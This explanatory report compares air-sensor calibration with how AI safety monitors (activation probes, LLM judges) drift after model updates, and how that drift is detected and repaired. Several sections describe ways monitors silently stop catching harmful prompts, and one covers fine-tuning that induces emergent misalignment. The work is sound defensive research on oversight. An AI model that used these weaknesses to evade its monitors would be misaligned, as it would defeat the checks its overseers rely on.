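Gäbel and Hertig tested whether regular recalibration improves accuracy. They used their two sensor boxes to simulate a rotation in which one box measures in the field while the other collects new pairs of readings at the station. The boxes swap places every one, two or three months. This keeps a sensor at the field site at all times, but it requires a second box and produces a record that alternates between two instruments.

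The researchers first calibrated both boxes on data from January to June 2022. They used linear regression, ridge regression (which keeps the coefficients small), a random forest, and gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They then compared these single calibrations with versions that also used the new pairs from the rotation.

For ozone, monthly rotation worked best. It barely improved R², which was already between 0.79 and 0.98 in the separate test periods, but it often reduced bias and error. The hardest test was the first month, from 10 June, when ozone was high. At most two models met EPA's error target of 5 ppb that month, both tree-based and on the monthly schedule. Without recalibration, the two linear methods were safer.

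The longer intervals did worse partly because of the seasons. On the three-month schedule, the box that was in the field from June to September had no summer pairs for its calibration. Its tree-based models therefore had few examples of high ozone and, like the random forest in Denver, could not extrapolate.

The study probably overstates how much recalibration would improve live readings, because the researchers fitted each final model to all of a box's calibration periods, including those after the month being tested. The gains in the first test month must have come from later data, since no swap had happened yet. An agency could use this method to correct its records at the end of the year, but not to publish better figures in June.

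The particle sensors needed much less maintenance. With a single calibration, all the models met EPA's targets for R², intercept and RMSE in every test period. The slope was outside its target range in the first period, and only linear regression with recalibration brought it back into range. The European scheme is stricter for one of the two boxes. Without recalibration, linear regression put that box in Class 2 and the other in Class 1. Recalibration helped the weaker box reach Class 1 more consistently. How often to recalibrate therefore depends on the intended use as well as the sensor.

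### When the model under a probe changes

A developer can update a language model in several ways. *Quantization* stores its weights with fewer digits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on new examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes after twelve such updates to two open models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Repeating the tests across different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

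Quantization did little harm, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 comparisons. LoRA fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43%, and LoRA on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. About one probe in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning. The probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons across all updates, compared with 8% for the probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

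Small losses in AUROC can hide larger losses in recall. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. These recall figures are rough because a 1% rate on about 150 harmless test items depends on one or two of them.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A linear probe measures how far activations lie along one direction, and fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless text. If that direction rotates by 30°, the old probe still captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation.

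However, the size of the turn is a poor guide to how much a probe's performance drops. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports turns of 30° to 35° after distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), but the AUROC of the old probes changed by no more than about 0.01.

### Same ranking, different false-alarm rate

A company that keeps an old probe after a model update usually keeps the probe's threshold too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updates affect both. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, they trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the underlying model with a newer release.

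In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to about 151,000 false flags per million harmless prompts. Yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any other test. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which are a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70.

Recall rose from 40% to 79% in the same test because harmful and harmless prompts both scored higher, so more of each exceeded the old threshold. The probe had not become better at telling them apart.

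The opposite happened once, when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because a company might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising it was missing most attacks.

The tests can't show how often such failures happen in practice. In the first nine tests, most updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine tests mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. There, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. In the first group, Shire and Kim gave every model plain text, without the formatting that instruction-following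 models normally receive. The worst case comes from that group, so it may overstate the risk for a company running an ordinary chatbot.

### A model based on the mean and spread

Shire and Kim explain most of the change in the false-positive rate with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation (or spread) of the scores of harmless prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − mean) / spread)

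where T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that harmless scores originally have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. The update changes the mean and the spread, but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Mean after the update | Spread after the update | (T − mean) / spread | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
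| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.83 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.52 | 6.4% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.2% |

A shift in the mean corresponds to a change in a sensor's offset, and a change in the spread corresponds to a change in its sensitivity. Both have a large effect because the threshold lies in the thin tail of the curve, where a small shift can put many more items past it. For the same reason, the false-positive rate changes by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by almost 5. In Shire and Kim's tests, the rate at least doubled or halved in eleven cases with a 1% threshold, but in only six with a 5% threshold.

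Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, so the researchers shifted and stretched the actual scores from before the update to match the new mean and spread, then counted how many passed the threshold. This estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons at various layers of the models. Many of those were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Of the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the estimate was within that factor in 17, compared with 9 when only the shift in the mean was used.

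The bell-curve model can explain a change in the false-alarm rate but can't forecast one, because it needs scores from the updated AI model. Once the developer has those scores, they can also count how many stored harmless prompts now pass the threshold. Across 156 layer-level comparisons from the first group, counting identified 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 92% for a bell-curve estimate from the mean and spread and 2% for a rule based on AUROC.

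AUROC doesn't reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the harmful prompts in the example have a mean score of 3 and a spread of 1. AUROC is then 0.98, and the threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of them. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, each harmful prompt still scores higher than the same harmless ones, so AUROC remains 0.98. But the false-positive rate rises to 3.4% and recall to 88%. If the update subtracts 0.5 instead, the false-positive rate falls to 0.2% and recall to 57%. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change their order either. AUROC falls only when the update moves harmful and harmless prompts differently enough to change which ones score higher.

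Updates can also damage the ranking, as Duan's larger losses of AUROC show. Shire and Kim found a median loss of about 0.009 in nine fine-tuning runs, compared with Duan's 0.037 for LoRA. The two studies used different models, data and probes, and Shire and Kim couldn't determine which of these differences explains the gap. A developer therefore has to check both the ranking and the false-positive rate.

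### Resetting, realigning and retraining

The main repairs correct different faults.

| Repair | What it needs | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless prompts, no new labels | Returns to target | Depends on how well the old probe still ranks prompts |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both the old and new models | Often still off target | Can improve if the update damaged the ranking |
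| Retrain the probe and set a new threshold | Labelled harmful and harmless examples, often the original ones | Returns to target | Usually recovers most of what the update cost, but not always |

To reset the threshold, the developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and finds the score that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of their first nine tests, and the average false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The developer has to keep the text of the prompts, because their old scores can't be used to reset the threshold. The prompts must also resemble the traffic for which the developer set the original threshold, and they must be protected from tampering.

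A reset does not always return recall to its level before the update. In the worst case, the update raised recall from 40% to 79%, and the reset then lowered it to 35%. On a second dataset with the same update, recall was 71% before the update and 63% after the reset. In the other tests, recall after the reset was close to its earlier level or higher. To measure recall after a reset, the developer has to score harmful prompts with known labels, but can reuse the labeled prompts from before the update.

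Small samples make the reset imprecise. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a test that used 100 harmless prompts to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. On new prompts, the rates were between 4% and 9%. With 100 prompts, sampling alone gives a 5% rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

A company without stored prompts might instead adjust the threshold until the monitor flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works only if the harmful share of traffic stays the same. In Shire and Kim's simulation, that share rose from 1% to 5% during the update. Harmful prompts took up most of the fixed number of flags, so the threshold moved too high. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

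Realignment is meant to let the old probe work on the new activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after an update and fitted a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. For personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

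Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That is a low bar, and it doesn't cover the threshold. Shire and Kim tested realignment in 27 cases. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. It was still that far off in 13 cases when they allowed only rotations and reflections. The ranking hadn't needed repair in any of these cases, so they don't contradict Duan's results for damaged probes. But a developer who realigns a probe still has to check the threshold and probably reset it.

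Retraining a monitor requires labelled examples, but one that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless can reuse its old labels after a model update, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model reads it. The developer can run the original texts through the new model and fit a new probe without paying for more reviews. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) calls this inexpensive and usually preferable to transferring an old probe when the texts are still available. Air agencies can't recalibrate this way because an aged sensor cannot measure past air again.

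The old labels don't apply when the monitor judges the model's own answers, because the updated model gives different answers that somebody has to review. The company may also have deleted the original texts for privacy reasons.

Retraining a monitor also does not always restore its full performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while reinforcement learning trained a model to write code. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was left unchanged, but only to 0.792 when it was refitted at each stage, so retraining recovered about half of the drop.

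Developers can also design the probe for reuse from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) choose several hundred fixed texts as anchors. They describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, and train the probe on these angles. With 300 anchors, each text is described by 300 numbers that have the same meaning in every model, whatever the model's size. After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model and doesn't need any labels.

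This makes the probe more robust to updates, but it still needs checking. Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between different models, choosing the source probe by its results on models they had already labelled. On one set of harmful exchanges, the transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for an anchored probe trained on the same model. Some transfers failed even though a probe trained directly on the new model detected the property well.

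### Keeping the meaning of a score

Developers also retrain monitors to catch new kinds of attack, even when the underlying model hasn't changed. A score of 0.8 from the new monitor may then correspond to a different false-positive rate than 0.8 did from the old one, which disrupts every team and program that relies on the scores.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) avoids this by calibrating each release on harmless samples across the whole range of scores instead of at one threshold. The method converts each raw score into an estimate of the share of harmless items that would score at least as high. A team that wants a 0.1% false-positive rate can then keep the same setting from one release to the next. In one test, the actual rates were within 2.3% of the target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so a 1% target would give an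 actual rate of at most about 1.02%. At a target of 0.01%, the error was up to 7.2%.

The calibrated score doesn't measure the probability of harm. It also doesn't keep recall constant, since a better monitor should catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### Monitors carried between fine-tuning runs

Some monitors track the training process. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a cheap monitor to detect this effect in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Its signal is the change in activations that makes an ordinary probe drift.

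The monitor tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, using a direction in the model's activations found for each trait before fine-tuning. At regular intervals during training, it runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activations have moved along each direction. A regression converts the seven measurements into a predicted share of harmful answers, and the monitor raises a flag when that share exceeds 6%. The expensive reference is GPT-4o, which grades the model's actual answers to test questions.

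On new datasets, with the same four models and the same kind of LoRA training, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues then switched to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and kept the same monitor and threshold. AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. Activations had moved gradually over about 60 steps of LoRA training, but under full fine-tuning they moved mostly within the first 10 steps, so the old relation between movement and harm no longer held.

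Moving the monitor to a new model could be worse. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest version missed every dangerous checkpoint, while a simpler linear version missed 34.5%. Refitting the random forest with data from that model reduced its misses to 16.4%. Refitting requires new reviews, because GPT-4o has to grade answers from several training runs of the new model, including some that turn out dangerous. With nearly all the dangerous runs removed from the calibration data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

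Recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The monitor measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, and a model that starts out harmful may remain harmful without moving far.

### When to recalibrate

Air sensors need a recalibration schedule because they age, whereas a probe doesn't age while its model stays the same. The probe's traffic may still change, but the natural time to check it is before each model update goes live.

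The size of an update does not reliably predict whether it needs checking. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model for 25, 100 and 400 steps on three sets of examples, and the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after only 25 steps. The content of the examples mattered more. At the worst-affected layer, the rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on examples meant to make the model safer. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful, though the researchers offer this only as an interpretation. They ran each kind of training once, on a single model.

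Checking the false-positive rate takes one run of the stored prompts, so a developer can do it after every update. Checking recall may require new reviews, especially for monitors that judge a model's answers. To decide which probes to check first, Duan uses a model that predicts the loss of AUROC from the type of update and the properties of the original probe. When 30% of the probes could be checked, this method found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Its advantage was smallest for a language model it hadn't seen, and Duan recommends it only for setting priorities, not for replacing measurements of the updated probe.

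## How can drift be detected, and how can one tell which instrument moved?

A developer who updates a model can check its probes the same day, but some changes come without notice. Dirt slowly blocks a sensor's inlet, and a company that rents its expensive reviewer from another firm may never learn that the model behind it has changed. The only sign may be a change in the readings, which could mean that the cheap instrument drifted, that the reference drifted, or that the air or the AI traffic being monitored really changed.

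### Comparing a sensor with a distant station

An air agency that can't put a reference instrument beside every sensor can compare a sensor with a station some distance away. Miskell, Alberti and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable data from low cost ozone sensors in a hierarchical network*, tested this on about 65 ozone sensors in and around Los Angeles. They compared each sensor with a *proxy*, a regulatory station at another site where ozone follows a similar pattern. Ten of the sensors also stood beside regulatory stations, so the team could check the method's results for those ten.

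A sensor and its proxy measure different air, so their readings for any one hour may differ even when both work perfectly. The method therefore compares the spread of their hourly readings over the past three days, which is long enough for brief local differences to average out. It estimates the sensor's error from the means and standard deviations:

slope = proxy's standard deviation / sensor's standard deviation

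offset = proxy's mean − slope × sensor's mean

Suppose the proxy's readings average 40 parts per billion (ppb) with a standard deviation of 20, and the sensor's readings average 24 ppb with a standard deviation of 12. The slope is 20 / 12, or 1.67, and the offset is 40 − 1.67 × 24, or 0. The sensor seems to have lost 40% of its sensitivity, and multiplying its readings by 1.67 corrects them.

The method also uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each instrument's readings below each concentration and finds the largest gap. If 70% of the sensor's readings are below 30 ppb but only 40% of the proxy's are, the gap at 30 ppb is 30 percentage points. With 72 hourly readings from each instrument, a gap of more than about 23 points is significant at the 5% level. To filter out short spells of unusual weather, the method raises an alarm only when at least one of these conditions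 lasts for more than five days: the test is significant, the slope is outside 0.7 to 1.3, or the offset is more than 5 ppb from zero.

Over seven months, the alarms identified the sensors that had drifted because of dirty inlet filters and one that had been badly calibrated at the factory. By the end, the uncorrected readings were off by 6 to 16 ppb on average, depending on the sensor, while the corrected ones had stayed within 2 to 8 ppb. The nearest regulatory station was the best proxy overall. Several members of the team work for or own shares in Aeroqual, which makes the sensors.

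Weissert, Miskell and colleagues (2019) tested how often such a check raises false alarms by applying it to nine regulatory stations, using some as proxies for others (*Hierarchical network design for nitrogen dioxide measurement in urban environments, part 1*). The stations were all well maintained, so every alarm was false. Proxies with similar roads and elevation typically gave less than 0.1% false alarms, even though nitrogen dioxide varies sharply over short distances. The check did worse in a partly enclosed valley, where the nearest station was a better proxy, and in light winds, when local traffic determines what a station measures.

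### Real differences that look like faults

The sensor at Redlands, east of Los Angeles, set off all three alarms almost as soon as Miskell and colleagues installed it, but it was working properly. Redlands lies in a basin where ozone from the city collects, and it has little traffic to produce the nitric oxide that removes ozone. The sensor's lowest readings were therefore much higher than those of its proxy in San Bernardino, which is near rail yards and industry. The method applied a correction anyway, which made the low readings less accurate, though the corrected data still captured the ozone peaks. The team could tell that the sensor had been right only by comparing it with the regulatory station beside it.

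A developer can run the same kind of check by comparing a monitor's scores for one group of users with its scores for a similar group. They can also measure the false-alarm rate as Weissert and colleagues did, by running the check over a period when nothing is known to have changed. But an attack campaign within one group would look like a fault, just as the ozone at Redlands did, and rescaling that group's scores to match the other group's would hide the attack.

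### Faults that neighbours share

Nearby sensors can be compared with one another without a monitoring station. According to Maag and colleagues, such methods assume that neighbours measure nearly the same concentration, which is often false for air pollution. Some researchers therefore compare sensors only when the air is likely to be uniform. One team in Tokyo waited until nitrogen dioxide was below 10 ppb at four monitoring stations. Another used the hours from 1 to 4 a.m., when little traffic disturbs the ozone. Concentrations are mostly low under these conditions, so the comparisons can correct an offset but not a loss of sensitivity.

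Neighbours can also agree because they are all wrong in the same way. *Low Cost Sensor Networks; How Do We Know the Data are Reliable?* (Williams, 2019) calls cheap particle sensors "precisely inaccurate", since units from one manufacturer can match each other closely while matching a reference poorly. Some network methods assume that drift averages out to zero across many sensors. Dirt in ozone sensor inlets breaks this assumption because it lowers the readings of every sensor it affects. Miskell and colleagues tried the median of the whole network as a proxy, which worked well in the early months but became unreliable as sensors drifted.

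A manufacturing fault can affect many sensors at once. Searle, Kaur and Kelly (2023), in *Identifying a performance change in the Plantower PMS 5003 particulate matter sensor*, documented such a change in one of the most common low-cost particle sensors. In the PurpleAir user forum thread *New version of Plantower PMS5003*, a user reported a difference between two new units and three old ones running beside them. The company replied that it had received a batch with the problem and now checks every unit before shipping. Comparing units from different batches exposed a fault that comparing the two lasers inside one device might have missed, because both could have had it.

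AI monitors have this problem in an extreme form because all copies of a probe are identical. An update to the underlying model that shifts the scores affects every copy in the same way, so comparing copies can't reveal the shift. To detect it, the developer needs a different kind of monitor, an expensive reviewer, or items with known correct labels.

### Taking a trusted instrument to the site

A travelling sensor can settle a case like Redlands. A technician calibrates it at a station, runs it beside the suspect sensor, then returns it to the station to check that the journey hasn't affected it. If the two sensors agree, the local air really is different; if not, the suspect sensor has probably drifted. Miskell and colleagues tried this at three sites without stations, and the two sensors agreed to within 10 ppb, which is close enough to expose a large fault but not to confirm an offset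 of 5 ppb.

*Approaches to Air Sensor Calibration*, a 2018 conference poster by Stanton, Pavlovic and colleagues, compared taking a travelling sensor to each site with driving a mobile laboratory of reference instruments there. The laboratory can find failed sensors and sites where the usual correction doesn't fit, but it costs the most and can stay only briefly. A travelling sensor costs somewhat less and can stay longer, but it adds its own errors to the comparison.

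These errors can build up if each corrected sensor is used to correct the next. Maag and colleagues trace the build-up to ordinary regression, which adds some error at each step. Geometric mean regression, another way of fitting the line, avoids the build-up when the correction consists only of an offset and a slope.

For an AI monitor, the counterpart of the visit is sending a random sample of the suspicious traffic to the expensive reviewer. If the reviewer confirms that harm has become more common, the traffic has changed. If the reviewer finds the usual amount of harm but the monitor flags far more than before, its false-positive rate has risen, either because the monitor drifted or because harmless users are asking about new subjects. Rerunning stored prompts through the monitor can separate these causes, since their text hasn't changed.

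### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A developer who samples traffic continuously will want to test for drift continuously. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Each further test adds another chance of a false alarm, so with ten separate batches of data the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and with fifty it is 92%.

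Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. Ten equally spaced tests then have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the chance keeps growing, and a developer who never stops testing will eventually get one.

Dividing the 5% among a planned number of tests would solve this. With 1,000 tests, each would have to be significant at the 0.005% level. But the monitoring would then be slow to react, and the developer would have to know in advance when it will end.

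### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An *e-process* is a running score of the evidence that something has changed. It starts at 1, and the developer multiplies it by a new factor after each observation. The factors must average no more than 1 as long as nothing has changed. To limit false alarms to 5%, the developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20 (1 / 0.05).

Suppose a monitor and a reviewer agreed on 90% of randomly chosen items when the developer calibrated the monitor. To test whether agreement has fallen, the developer keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.9 each time the two agree and by 1.9 each time they disagree. A score of 20 triggers an alarm. If they still agree 90% of the time, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9, or exactly 1. If agreement has fallen to 70%, the average factor is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.9, or 1.2. Because gains and losses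 compound, the score typically grows by only about 13% per review, reaching 20 after about 25 reviews. With steady growth of 5% per review, the alarm would come after 62 reviews.

The limit on false alarms comes from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose 1,000 monitors haven't changed and each starts with a score of 1, so the scores total 1,000. Each update multiplies a score by a factor that averages no more than 1, and the developer stops updating any score that reaches 20. The expected total therefore never rises above 1,000. Fifty scores of 20 already add up to 1,000, so at most 50 of the 1,000 monitors, or 5%, can be expected ever to raise a false alarm, however often the developer checks and however long the monitoring lasts.

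Stricter limits add a fairly modest delay. A 1% limit raises the alarm level from 20 to 100, which takes 95 steps to reach instead of 62 if growth is 5% per step.

The developer can choose the factors freely as long as each choice depends only on past observations. In the example, the factor has the form

factor = 1 + λ × (0.9 − x)

where x is 1 if monitor and reviewer agree and 0 if they disagree, and λ is the size of the bet that agreement has fallen. The factors 0.9 and 1.9 come from setting λ to 1. This is too bold for small changes. If agreement has fallen only to 85%, the score takes about 450 reviews to reach 20 with a λ of 1, but about 245 with a λ of 0.56.

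A bold bet also shrinks the score while nothing is wrong, which delays a later alarm. With λ at 1 and agreement still at 90%, the score typically falls by 3% per review, to about 0.05 after 100 reviews. If agreement then drops to 70%, the alarm takes about 51 reviews instead of 25. Many e-processes therefore set λ from past data, so that the bet stays small until signs of a change appear.

### Raising the alarm sooner with cheap labels

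*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting when a deployed model's error rate has risen too far. The method combines continuous checking with prediction-powered inference. At each step it receives one item with a true label and 15 without. A second model predicts the labels of the 15, and the method uses the true labels to correct the bias in those predictions.

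The method uses these data to calculate a lower bound on the model's average error rate since monitoring began. The bound relies on the same kind of mathematics as the e-process and holds at all steps simultaneously. The method raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The estimate of the original rate includes a margin for sampling error. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the second model's guesses are.

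| Test | True error crosses the limit | Alarm with cheap labels added | Alarm with true labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
| Image classifier with increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

Labels guessed by a model shortened the detection delay by about 12% in the language model test and 20% in the image test. At one true label per step, this saved 30 and 40 true labels, respectively. A better labelling model helped more. In the question-answering test, the average alarm came at step 509 with labels from a small Qwen model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test shown in the table.

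These delays come with a loose limit on false alarms, a 25% chance of one, and Zhang and colleagues would have had longer delays with a stricter limit. Averaging over the whole period also makes the method slow to react after a long spell of good performance. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of items for 1,000 steps and then on 30%, and the developer tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The average since the start takes another 333 steps to pass 15%, and until then the method has nothing to detect.

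### When the expensive judge changes

All of this assumes the true labels are right. If a language model supplies them, an update to that model can change the labels while the system under review stays the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for telling whether the labeling model or the system under review has changed.

In one setup, two language models score the quality of a product's answers. A cheap judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) scores every answer, and a strong judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro), which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random 30%. A set of e-processes combines the two judges' scores to test whether quality has fallen. If the strong judge becomes harsher, the e-processes can raise an alarm even though the product hasn't changed.

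Li's remedy is an *anchor set* of 200 answers that people have already rated. The strong judge scores a randomly chosen anchor after every fifth item of ordinary traffic. Because the anchors and their human ratings never change, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can change only if the judge does, even if the product gets worse. Technicians check gas analysers on the same principle, using bottled gas of known concentration.

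With all scores between 0 and 1, Li rescales the gap as

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and compares it with g₀, the average gap when monitoring began. The e-process for a harsher judge uses the factor 1 + λ × (g₀ − g), and the one for a more lenient judge uses 1 + λ × (g − g₀). In one of Li's two datasets, the judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Two directions for each make ten e-processes, and ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall limit at 10%, each one has to reach 100 instead of 10.

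Suppose the judge starts scoring helpfulness 0.15 lower, so that g falls by 0.075. If λ is 1 and there is no noise, the score grows by 7.5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 items of ordinary traffic.

The verdict depends on which alarms sound and in what order. W is a waiting period, counted in items.

| Alarm about product quality | Alarm from the anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
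| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Earlier, or at most W items later | The judge changed |
| Yes | More than W items later, or never | The product got worse |

If both the judge and the product have changed, the team following this rule attributes the drift to the judge, because a changed judge can't provide reliable evidence about the product. The team then has to recalibrate the judge to find out whether the product also got worse.

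### Two real changes to a judge

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and ran each condition 60 times. The items came from two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts).

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, as might happen if a supplier switched models without notice. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The table shows how many runs out of 60 the anchors detected the change in.

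| Number of anchors | How often the judge scores one | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 | 50 |

With the largest anchor budget, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. In Li's comparison with other methods, the detection rate on HelpSteer2 is 97% instead of 100%, probably because two of the 60 alarms sounded before the change. The method did not attribute the change to the product in any run, but this was partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises scores.

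A harsher judge is therefore the better test of whether the method can correctly identify if the judge or the product changed. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two marks when unsure. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and up to 0.23 on TL;DR. Half of the 120 runs on each dataset also included a real drop in product quality, but the correct verdict in every run was that the judge had changed.

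With a waiting period of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on HelpSteer2. This fell to 18 runs with a wait of 150 items and 10 with a wait of 300. On TL;DR summaries, the same three waiting periods gave 5, 1 and 0 errors. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries than on HelpSteer2, so the change was detectable in the anchors sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

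The longer wait didn't reduce the method's ability to detect a real decline in the product. It detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, well within the 10% limit.

### The rolling test and its false alarms

Li also ran two older methods on the anchor scores. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares the average gap in a window of recent scores with its original value. It does this at the 5% level after every new anchor score. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large. Li set its alarm level using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed.

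| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The first figure in each cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR. The rolling test raised an alarm in every run, so its detection rate is the same for both changes. But in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR, the alarm came before the judge had changed, so a team using this test would soon learn to ignore it. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but missed most of the version changes.

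### Too few anchors

The method can fail badly if evidence accumulates faster in the product alarm than in the anchors. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25. With 200 anchors and one scored every 5 items, the anchors detected the change after a median of 120 items on HelpSteer2, and the method did not attribute the change to the product in any of the 120 runs.

Li then cut the budget to 50 anchors, with one scored every 20 items. The median delay rose to 420 items, and the product alarm typically sounded about 300 items before the anchor alarm. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the drift to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. A company in this position would get a definite but wrong answer and might roll back a product that was working properly.

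Sampling more traffic with the strong judge makes this failure more likely, because a changed judge then distorts the product alarm faster. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, 200 anchors and a 50-item waiting period, the share of runs in which the change was blamed on the product rose from 7% to 33% as the sampling rate increased from 10% to 30%. A developer who raises the sampling rate should therefore also score anchors more often or wait longer before blaming the product.

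The full method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the 30% sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. Li also describes a version that costs 21%. It scores an anchor only every 20 items and samples very little until evidence of a problem builds up, but it misses most drops in product quality.

The anchors are likely to be more useful for monitoring rare harms than the rest of the method, which relies on random samples of traffic, because a developer can include as many known harmful items in the anchor set as the test requires. The human labels must also stay valid, and Li recommends renewing them periodically in case the standard they reflect has changed.

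### Averages that hide local failures

Miskell and colleagues reported that the uncorrected sensors in Los Angeles matched the regulatory network well on average, even though some individual sensors had drifted badly. A check on the network's average would have missed the drift in those sensors.

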